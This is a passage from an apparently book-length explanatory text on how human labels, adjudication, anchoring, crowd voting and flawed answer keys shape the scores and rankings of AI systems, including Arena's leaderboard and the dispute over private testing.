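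Most sections had only one adjudicator from each group, but some had two, which made it possible to measure agreement. The chance figures in the table follow from how often each group reported an error.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with two adjudicators | 114 | 203 |
| Both reported an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both reported no error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
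| Agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80% | 62% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The experts' 81 per cent agreement is almost exactly what chance would produce among people who report an error nearly nine times out of ten, so it is very weak evidence that they could tell sound sections from faulty ones. Only twice did two experts find no error in the same section. This doesn't prove that they judged badly, since alpha falls when most items belong to one category, and the researchers had picked these sections because somebody suspected an error. Cecil and Freedman recommend treating the adjudicators as an additional perspective rather than a final authority.

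The model judge appeared far better or worse depending on the answer key. Precision is the share of flagged sections that are marked as errors in the key, and recall is the share of sections marked as errors in the key that the annotator or model flagged.

| Answer key | Who is being scored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts settle disputes | Individual first-pass annotators | 87% | 21% |
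| Medical experts settle disputes | Model judge | 90% | 71% |
| Fact-checkers settle disputes | Individual first-pass annotators | 75% | 20% |
| Fact-checkers settle disputes | Model judge | 90% | 80% |
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | Model judge | 2% | 83% |

The judge's output was the same in every row. The unanimous key listed only six errors. The judge found five of them, but it also flagged more than 200 sections that every first-pass annotator had passed. These counted as false alarms, so its precision was 2 per cent. A developer with only this key would have rejected the judge as useless. After experts reviewed the disputed sections, most of the apparent false alarms were counted as correct detections.

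However, the 90 per cent figure is biased in the judge's favour, because its flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. When it flagged a section that the annotators had passed, an adjudicator could confirm the error and add it to the key. If the judge and the annotators all missed an error, the section usually stayed in the key as correct, so the miss didn't lower the judge's score. To measure this advantage, Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 with the same prompt and then tried a Gemini model, without sending new findings to the adjudicators. Median precision fell to between 81 and 83 per cent, and recall to between 59 and 74 per cent. Some of the new false alarms may have been real errors that no adjudicator had reviewed. Recall was still about three times that of the human annotators.

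The annotators' recall was low partly because the two groups had different definitions of an error. Under their instructions, the annotators did not have to verify references, while the experts had to count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. But the annotators also overlooked serious problems. The experts reported an error that would hinder the patient's understanding or actions in 35 per cent of their initial judgements, which they made before reading any comments.

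Among the first-pass annotators, medical professionals caught 12 per cent of errors, students 22 per cent and AI researchers 37 per cent, measured against the experts' key. The comparison is rough because the groups labelled different sections. One likely reason for the gap is that the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. Resnick and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when crowd workers searched for evidence about news articles.

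Cecil and Freedman also applied their method to MedExpert, another team's collection of chatbot answers on pregnancy and mental health. The model judge reported errors in 65 sections where the original annotators had found none, and medical experts confirmed 51 of them (78 per cent). The experts also reviewed 59 sections where the annotators had marked an error and the judge had not, and upheld only 32. The original annotators therefore seem to have marked some errors wrongly and missed others, although they worked to a narrower definition of error. The experts reviewed only disputed sections, so these figures don't show how accurate the annotations are in the rest of the collection.

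### Seeing somebody else's answer first

The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study first judged each section without seeing anyone else's comments, and reported an error in 65 per cent of cases. They then read comments from the annotators and the model judge. Experts who had found no error, or who had said they would need to do research, had to judge the section again, "assuming the comments are correct". The share of cases in which experts reported an error rose to 85 per cent.

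Nearly every expert who had wanted to do research now reported an error, as did about a third of those who had found none. The comments may well have drawn attention to real mistakes, but the experts had been told to assume the comments were correct, so their agreement is little evidence that the comments were right. Experts who had reported an error at first did not get the second question, so the comments could add reported errors to the key but were unlikely to remove any. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge the risk that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway an adjudicator. Their fact-checkers were a partial safeguard because they had to look for evidence, but they too read the comments before searching.

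Anchoring is the pull that a value people have already seen exerts on their judgment. Berzak, Huang and colleagues measured its effect on answer keys for grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). Researchers often make these keys by running a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, and asking people to correct its output. Berzak's team wanted to know whether the corrected key favours the parser that produced the first draft.

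The team had five students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had months of experience with the task, work on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third student corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another, RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the draft. This gave the team three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words that each parser analysed correctly according to each key.

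| | Key from human drafts | Key from Turbo's drafts | Key from RBG's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 84.9% | 87.9% |

The two parsers are nearly tied on the key that began with a person's analysis. On each key that began with a parser's output, that parser wins by three to four points. A researcher who compared them on either of those keys would have declared a winner whose lead came from the labelling method.

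Higher scores don't prove that the corrected keys were worse, since a parser's draft might have helped reviewers see the right analysis. The fifth student therefore compared the three keys wherever they differed, without knowing their origins. When judging the relations between words, the students in this role preferred the human-draft key to Turbo's 61.5 per cent of the time and to RBG's 57.7 per cent. The preference rose to roughly 80 per cent when the reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser had produced. When both parsers had produced it, the judges were almost evenly divided. Berzak and colleagues therefore found that the parsers' drafts had made the keys worse, mostly through errors peculiar to one parser. Their human-draft key may have been affected by anchoring too, because the second student saw the first one's analysis and left about 95 per cent of the words unchanged.

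Good suggestions can also improve labels. In Beck, Lee and colleagues' *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), 21 students sorted German tweets by the attitude expressed to pandemic restrictions. Students without suggestions matched the experts' labels on 71 per cent of the check items, compared with 91 per cent for students who saw suggestions from a fixed model and 83 per cent for those whose model learned from their own labels. Agreement also rose, from a kappa of 0.48 without suggestions to 0.78 with the fixed model and 0.65 with the one that learned.

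But the fixed model's suggestions were right on 97 per cent of the check items, so a student who accepted every one would have scored higher than the group did. Only about two of the 60 suggestions were wrong, too few to test whether students notice bad advice. The suggestions were probably this accurate because the check items came from the 200 tweets that the researchers had used to develop the model. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68 per cent of the time. Beck and colleagues point out that students rejected more than a quarter of all suggestions and did not become more accepting over time. But without expert labels for the other tweets, we can't tell whether they rejected the right suggestions.

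Berzak's reviewers favoured the drafts they saw even though they didn't know where the drafts came from, so hiding the source is not enough to prevent anchoring. A project can ask reviewers to record their own answer first and keep it alongside the revised one, as Cecil and Freedman did. It could also withhold the comments from a random half of the reviewers. Comparing the two halves would show how much the comments changed reviewers' answers, and checking the changed labels against outside evidence would show whether they became more accurate.

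### Letting the annotators argue

Discussion also shows people one another's answers, but with reasons. Drapeau and colleagues designed MicroTalk, a system in which a crowd worker answers a question, writes a justification, reads an argument for the opposite answer and then decides whether to change their answer. Another worker wrote that argument earlier, so it may not address the reader's mistake.

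*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the prepared arguments with live conversation. It pairs workers who gave different answers and lets them question each other in a chat window until they agree or decide to stop. When workers judged whether a sentence supports a claim about where someone lived, their individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for MicroTalk. On a word-association task with many possible answers, it rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent.

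When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Discussion therefore improves accuracy only if the person who is right wins more than half of the arguments. Return to the two annotators who are each right 70 per cent of the time and disagree on 42 per cent of questions. If the one who is right always has a 90 per cent chance of persuading the other, accuracy after discussion is

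0.49 + 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.868

This is a gain of almost 17 points, about the same as in Cicero. If the more confident person always wins, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the result is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, which is no gain. The two annotators end up agreeing on every question in both cases, so agreement after a discussion is not evidence that the discussion made their answers more accurate.

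In early trials of Cicero, Chen and colleagues noticed that arguments persuaded people more when they referred to the task's instructions. They reorganised the instructions for the task about where people lived into five short, named rules that workers could cite, and they admitted only workers who passed a training test. Under these conditions, a worker who has misread a rule can discover the mistake, and a correct answer has an advantage over one that is merely argued with confidence. Two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may have no such rule to cite, and if one gives way, it may be because the other is more stubborn. Discussion also starts only when somebody disagrees, so errors that everyone shares go uncorrected, as they do with an adjudicator.

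Three retina specialists settled their disagreements in a similar way in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). They graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They first worked alone, then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus. Of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse, the individual specialists had detected between 74 and 82 per cent and their majority vote had detected 88.1 per cent, while discussion identified the remaining 11.9 per cent.

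Some of these changes were almost certainly corrections. Dust on a camera lens can look like a sign of disease, and the specialists learned to recognise such marks because they recurred across many images. The discussions also showed that some specialists had been using the wrong distance when deciding whether to refer patients for swelling of the central retina. The team then reassessed every image that might show this condition, including those not in dispute, so it could also correct mistakes on which the specialists had agreed.

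Still, Krause and colleagues judged the vote against the consensus reached in discussion, so wherever the two differed, the vote counted as wrong. The study had no independent test, such as a later examination of the patients, that could have shown the vote to be right. If all three specialists missed a case, they didn't discuss it, and it counted as healthy.

The specialists also settled some disputes by agreeing on finer boundaries between the grades, because the published definitions left grey areas. They said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. Another doctor could therefore follow the published scale correctly and still disagree with their grades on borderline images. The discussion made the grading of these images consistent, but a different group of three specialists might have chosen different boundaries.

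### Choosing the jury

All the methods so far leave the decision to whoever is available. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers openly choose whose views should count. Its system uses a dataset of annotators' labels and characteristics to learn to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for example by reserving a number of seats for women or for members of another group. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset and averages their predicted labels, then reports the median of those averages.

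Consider again the comment on a woman's engineering lecture, "Great talk. Who wrote it for you?" Suppose that 80 per cent of women engineers would call it sexist, compared with 25 per cent of other annotators. A jury of twelve with two seats for women engineers would have an average of

2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.25 = 4.1

votes for "sexist". With eight seats for women engineers and four for others, the average would be 7.4, and the verdict would usually change. Nobody has changed their mind about the comment. The developer has only decided whose opinion to ask for, as every requester does when recruiting a crowd, but here the decision is explicit and other people can challenge it.

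The system can't determine which jury is right, because that depends on what the label is for. When a question has a factual answer, changing the jury makes the verdict more accurate only if its members know more about the question than other people do.

The jurors' votes are predictions, since the annotators never see the new item. Gordon and colleagues model each annotator individually, which fits Orlikowski's finding that a person's past labels predict their future ones much better than demographic details do. But a characteristic such as "woman engineer" only determines which annotators can fill a seat. If the dataset contains three women engineers, every seat reserved for that group depends on how those three label items, and they may not be typical. A developer can also try several juries before choosing one. Publishing the verdicts of all of them would let readers see which labels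 depend on the jury's composition.

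## What crowds reward when they judge AI-written answers

Crowd workers who judge a chatbot's recipe or poem have no answer key, so their preferences become the score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) includes a recipe for sloe gin in which a chatbot promises a delicious, easy drink and says that sloes are prune plums. A reader may like the answer for its cheerful tone and tidy list of ingredients. The recipe may also be useful, since gin with plums, sugar and cinnamon is probably drinkable. But the answer is wrong, because sloes are the small, sour fruit of the blackthorn. A high score from a crowd could mean that people like an answer, that it is useful or that it is correct. Experiments since 2021 suggest that a high score is much better evidence that people like an answer than that it is correct.

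### Telling machine text from human text

In 2021 many researchers measured the quality of machine-written text by asking crowd workers how human it seemed. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether workers could tell it from human writing. They gave 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk five passages each from stories, local news articles or recipes. People had written some of the passages, and GPT-2 or GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, had generated the rest. Workers identified the source correctly 57.9 per cent of the time in the GPT-2 groups but only 49.9 per cent of the time in the GPT-3 groups, about the same as random guessing. With both models, they chose "definitely" for about half of their answers. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote on the GPT-3 passages would have been no more accurate than a single worker.

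Workers may fail to tell two texts apart because the texts are equally good, but the reasons these workers gave suggest that many were not judging the content. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 explanations from the GPT-3 groups and found nearly twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling and tone, as about meaning. Workers disagreed about whether spelling and grammar mistakes were a sign of a human writer or a machine. Three practice passages with explained answers doubled the share of remarks about meaning to 50 per cent, but accuracy rose only to 55 per cent. The texts also ended soon after 100 words, so readers had little chance to notice a story or recipe going wrong.

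### Stories rated alone and side by side

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked people to rate the quality of stories instead of guessing who wrote them. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit and paired each with a human story and a story by GPT-2, neither longer than 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three English teachers did the same. The table shows average ratings for relevance and likability. The ranges come from three groups of workers who rated the same human stories on different days.

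| Raters | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 | Likability, human | Likability, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw only one kind of story | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.37 to 3.73 | 3.42 |
| Workers who saw both kinds together | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | 3.82 | 2.54 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them about as relevant as other workers rated the human ones, even though GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences. When workers saw both kinds of story together, they clearly preferred the human ones. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that workers who read only incoherent stories rate them more generously.

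The teachers told the human stories from GPT-2's without seeing them side by side. Their training may have helped, as may having rated all 200 human stories a week before starting on GPT-2's. Most workers rated only one or two stories, so they had little to compare them with. Many workers also hurried. Discarding everyone who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story would have removed about 42 per cent of the ratings. The teachers cost $187.50 per 200 stories and the workers $144, so using the crowd saved only $43.50.

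Even the teachers agreed no more than chance would predict on how likable individual stories were, but their alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.54. Whether a story follows its prompt is partly a matter of fact, while liking it is mostly a matter of taste. On average, the teachers still liked the human stories more.

### Translations ranked by crowds and professionals

A fluent translation can misstate the original, and a reader who does not check it against the original will not notice. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, compared several ways of judging entries from WMT 2020, an annual translation competition. Professional translators marked every error, up to five per passage. A passage lost five points for each major error, one for most minor errors, and 25 if it was hopelessly garbled. A separate group of professionals and a new group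 of crowd workers rated each translation from 0 to 6. The table shows where five of the ten Chinese-to-English translations finished under each method.

| Translation | Competition's crowd | New crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
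| THUNLP (machine) | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| DiDi_NLP (machine) | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |

The competition's crowd ranked a professional human translation last of nine, partly because of how the task was set up. Those workers compared each entry with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, so they may have marked down a good translation for being worded differently. The new crowd could see the Chinese text and still ranked six entries above Human B.

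On the 0 to 6 scale, the new crowd's averages ranged from 4.83 to 5.11. Differences that small can easily be due to chance, especially since each passage had only one crowd rating, compared with three professional ones. The two groups of professionals worked separately and used different methods, but produced almost the same ranking. Most of the major errors they marked were errors of accuracy, which someone reading mainly for smooth English would probably miss.

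The new crowd did better on translations from English to German, where it agreed with the professionals that two human versions were the best. For a third human version, linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations that are easy to check.

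### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues asked one group of Prolific workers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and another group to rate the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

They then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and had workers check the new answers. Because the instructions might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

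| Tone of the answers | Workers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample covered five styles, so each of their percentages is based on roughly 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias could explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent. The cautious answers probably contained fewer mistakes because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers usually had four workers judge each answer and recorded the majority verdict, so they may also have lost errors that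 only one worker noticed.

Workers gave higher quality ratings to answers that sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the confident tone may not have caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also give a model more to be confident about. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) controlled the content more directly by using answers with deliberate flaws. When crowd workers, experts and language models compared them, answers with factual errors fared better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

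The models in these experiments are obsolete, and newer ones write so fluently that readers can rely even less on grammar to judge their answers. People can still miss mistakes in newer chatbots' answers even when they are looking for them. In Cecil and Freedman's 2026 study of medical answers, individual annotators caught only about a fifth of the errors listed in the final key.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

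The largest public vote on AI-written answers takes place on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), it began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its scores came to influence billions of dollars of investment.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting process. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which prevents people from choosing a model for its famous brand. Visitors also see the two answers side by side, the kind of comparison that helped Karpinska's workers.

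Arena could rank models by the share of votes they win, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each AI model has a score R, and the difference between two scores determines the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

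A computer searches for the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. In early September 2026, a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 Max twelfth with 1,489. Putting those scores into the formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−18 / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.902) ≈ 0.526

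If voters had to choose a winner, they would prefer the first-placed model to the twelfth-placed one only about 53 times out of 100. The leader would be expected to win 50.3 per cent of votes against the second-placed model, which had 1,505 points. Confirming so small an advantage in direct contests would take more than 100,000 votes. The top two scores had margins of error of five and four points, and 凤凰网 advises readers to treat such differences as ties.

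The method lets Arena rank models that voters have never compared directly. If voters prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C by six to one. That prediction can fail if A is best at programming and C is best at poetry. Each overall score therefore depends on who the visitors are and what mix of prompts they send.

Scores are also purely relative. Adding 50 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether voters have become harder to please in general. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen. Arena is a good place to study this because many of its models stay fixed for months while the public judging them changes.

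### Corrections for style

Longer answers with headings, bold type and bullet points may win votes for their appearance. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published *Does style matter?*, which estimated the effect of length and formatting and removed it from the scores. The ranking changed, and LMSYS concluded that style had a strong effect.

The correction adds style to the formula as a second reason an answer might win. For example, model A might lead model B by 40 points but usually write answers twice as long. If answers twice as long gain 50 points on average across all models, A's lead is due to length, and A would be 10 points behind after the correction.

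It is hard to know how much of that to remove, though, because people may prefer a longer answer for its extra information, and votes don't distinguish that from a preference for length itself. Arena later added a similar correction for how positive an answer sounds, but acknowledged that the analysis was observational and that positive answers might also be better ones. A developer could better isolate the effect of formatting by showing randomly chosen voters the same words with and without bullet points.

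Neither correction checks whether the answers are true. If two answers have the same length, layout and mood, the false one can still win.

### Llama 4 and the Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, one of which appeared near the top of the leaderboard. Voters had judged an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model that people could download. The score was evidence that voters liked the experimental version, but developers could learn little from it about the model they could use.

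Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous models on Arena's main site shortly before the release, plus 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. The study used two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers.

Choosing the highest of several scores also selects for good luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high, more than the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

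The part of the score that comes from luck should fade as a published model collects new votes. Real differences between versions last, so a company that picks its highest scorer will tend to release the version Arena's voters like best, whether or not it is the most accurate. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The typical gain is harder to estimate because the paper's simulation results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

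Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google together received about 40 per cent of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefit for other tasks was limited, which suggests that a model can get better at pleasing this crowd without improving much elsewhere.

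Eight of the paper's thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had begun the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models unusually rarely.

The site's operators rejected the conclusions, as The Decoder reported, although LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also thanked the researchers and promised improvements. One dispute, separate from the complaint about private testing, was over how much of the data concerned open models. The operators attributed 8.8 per cent to the paper and put the true share at 40.9 per cent. The two sides seem to have counted different things. The paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent for models whose developers release only the trained weights. Together these make 38.6 per cent, close to the operators' figure.

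Arena remained influential after the dispute. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena therefore has a commercial interest in keeping the goodwill of companies it ranks, which makes open rules about private testing more important. The site now has separate rankings for areas such as web development and video. In reporting them, 凤凰网 notes that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

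### Liked, useful or correct

Arena's votes are strong evidence of what its visitors like. Voters choose their own prompts and do not know which model wrote which answer, and there are enough of them to keep the leading models' margins of error small. People who never visit the site may have different preferences, for the same reasons that a crowd's labels may not match the public's.

The votes carry some information about correctness, since people sometimes notice mistakes and object to them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform's method after its first 240,000 votes, reports good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters. But overall agreement can be high even if the crowd is often wrong when the false answer is the more appealing one, and those are the cases that matter most here.

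A less accurate model can win such a vote by a clear margin. Suppose model A gets 90 per cent of questions right, while model B gets 80 per cent right but sounds more confident, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of the two answers is wrong, voters notice the mistake 20 per cent of the time and choose the correct answer. Otherwise they go by tone and choose B 60 per cent of the time. B then wins about 58 per cent of the votes and leads by about 60 rating points, despite making twice as many errors. More votes would shrink the margin of error around B's lead but leave B ahead.

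Careful voters would only partly solve this. Even if they noticed the mistake every time only one answer was wrong, B would still win about 52 per cent of the votes, because the models are both right or both wrong on 74 per cent of the questions, and voters decide those on tone. It is reasonable to choose the more pleasant of two correct answers, but a developer who wants to know which model makes fewer errors has to check the answers and count the errors separately.

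There is less evidence about usefulness, because people usually vote before following the advice. Some newer platforms ask for votes closer to the point of use. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, which shows programmers two competing pieces of code inside the software they are already using. DSArena itself collects blind votes on complete data analyses, asks voters for their reasons, and records objective features of how each analysis ran. Researchers can use those records to test whether people prefer analyses that work or ones that merely look good. A more direct test of usefulness would follow up after people had acted on an answer, for example by asking the reader of the sloe gin recipe how the drink turned out.

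## Does a different answer key change the verdict on an AI system?

Most answer keys used to compare AI systems contain some wrong or disputed labels. To find out whether those labels matter, researchers can replace them and score the same outputs again, so that any change in the scores comes from the labels. Such experiments suggest that a new key often changes the scores but usually doesn't change the ranking when one system is clearly better. The ranking is much more likely to change when the systems perform similarly, or when one of them has learned the habits of the people who made the key.

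### Search systems and their assessors

*Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) recounts a 1950s test in which two groups with competing indexing systems searched the same 15,000 documents for answers to 98 requests. Each group then judged which documents were relevant. Even after considering each other's choices, they agreed on only 30.9 per cent, and the test went no further. Later researchers avoided such disputes by using a single judge for each request, but the systems might rank differently under another judge's answer key.

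Voorhees tested this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs an annual comparison of search systems called TREC. One assessor had judged the documents for each search topic. For 49 topics, two more assessors independently judged up to 200 documents that the first had called relevant and 200 that the first had rejected. Saracevic reports that the three assessors' choices of relevant documents overlapped by 30 per cent on average. In a second study, with 50 topics and assessors from the University of Waterloo, the overlap was 33 per cent.

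Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems in the first study and 74 in the second, using different sets of judgements. To compare two rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs of systems in a different order) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide about the experiment, gives a mean tau of 0.938, so two keys put about 97 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order on average. With 33 systems there are 528 pairs, so about 16 would change order. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, concluded that comparisons between systems are stable despite substantial differences in the judgements.

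Adjudication made little difference to rankings in a similar test of question-answering systems. According to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, rankings based on different single-judge keys had a mean correlation (tau) of 0.963 with one another, and about 15 pairs of systems changed places on average. Their mean correlation with the ranking from an adjudicated key was 0.956, and about 18 pairs changed places on average.

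A system's absolute score, however, changes with the assessor and means little on its own, as Voorhees notes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. A stable ranking also depends on averaging over many topics. Saracevic describes one study with 100 queries in which average performance hardly changed with the judges, although results for individual queries often did. In another study, with only seven queries, different judgements changed the order of two search methods. The ranking also changed when Voorhees counted only highly relevant pages, because the systems that were best at finding those pages were not the best at finding relevant pages in general.

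### Why an imperfect key can still rank systems correctly

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions and a share e of its labels are wrong. A system with true accuracy a matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If the system's errors are unrelated to the key's, its score will be

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 70 per cent. The wrong labels lower both scores and narrow the gap from five points to four, but the better system still scores higher.

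Now suppose the weaker system repeats every mistake in the key. On 100 questions, it is wrong on the ten mislabelled questions and on 15 others. Only those 15 count as errors under the key, so the system scores 85 per cent and beats the better one by 11 points. Adding more questions of the same kind would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

The search systems in the 1990s experiments probably had little chance to gain this way, because most did not learn from large numbers of relevance judgements. Many newer systems do, and developers often choose between versions by testing them repeatedly on the same few collections.

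*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 TREC collection. The collection has 43 queries, and assessors grade short passages on a four-point scale from non-relevant to perfectly relevant. Eight researchers supplied the new judgements, two for each query.

The annotators agreed with the original assessors even less than those in Voorhees's study had, with an overlap of 0.15. The queries didn't explain what the searcher wanted, so each annotator had to guess. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) caused by cerebral palsy, the two annotators made different but reasonable guesses. One pictured someone trying to understand a sibling's future. The other rejected nearly every passage, picturing a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the connection between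 the two conditions.

The ranking of systems was again fairly stable, with a tau of 0.897 when Parry's team mixed old and new judgements and 0.879 when it used only the new ones. Older systems that match words mostly kept their places, while systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. GPT-4o, when used to reorder the results of a simple word-matching search, fell significantly in the ranking.

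Parry and colleagues suspect that repeated development on one collection has fitted some systems to the opinions of its original assessors. Their results don't prove this, because GPT-4o's rank was steadier when it started with results from a better search system. They attribute that difference to the model's sensitivity to the order of the passages it receives.

They also treated the new annotators as search systems, ranking passages by the annotators' grades and scoring the rankings against the original key. Ranking by their average grade scored about 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match with the key. The best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored 0.90 might have found better passages, but it might also have learned the preferences of the one assessor who graded each query. The same doubt applies to the best SNLI systems, which match the gold labels more often than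 individual annotators do.

### Mistakes in well-known tests

Some test labels are simply wrong, whereas people can disagree about relevance without anyone being wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that seemed improbable given a model's predictions, and crowd workers then checked the flagged items, confirming about half of the suspected errors. The paper estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across the ten test sets, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

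Large models tended to match the wrong labels more often than small ones, apparently because they had learned patterns in the labelling mistakes. On ImageNet, the small model ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled photographs had been about six percentage points higher. The test's actual errors did not change which of the two ranked higher, but a test with more errors could have led a developer to choose the worse model.

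Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If a key is wrong on 3 per cent of items, a system that matches it on 97 per cent may have made no mistakes. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues reviewed questions from 15 popular tests and corrected or removed the faulty ones to create what they called "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models of the time still made mistakes on the cleaned questions, including elementary mathematics problems. Those mistakes had been easy to overlook when developers could blame them on bad labels.

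Questions written by experts have the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very difficult academic questions, each with one recorded answer. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the recorded answers to about 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. If all of those answers are wrong, a system that always answers correctly would score about 71 per cent on that part of the exam, and a system could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

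### Three labels and a change of leader

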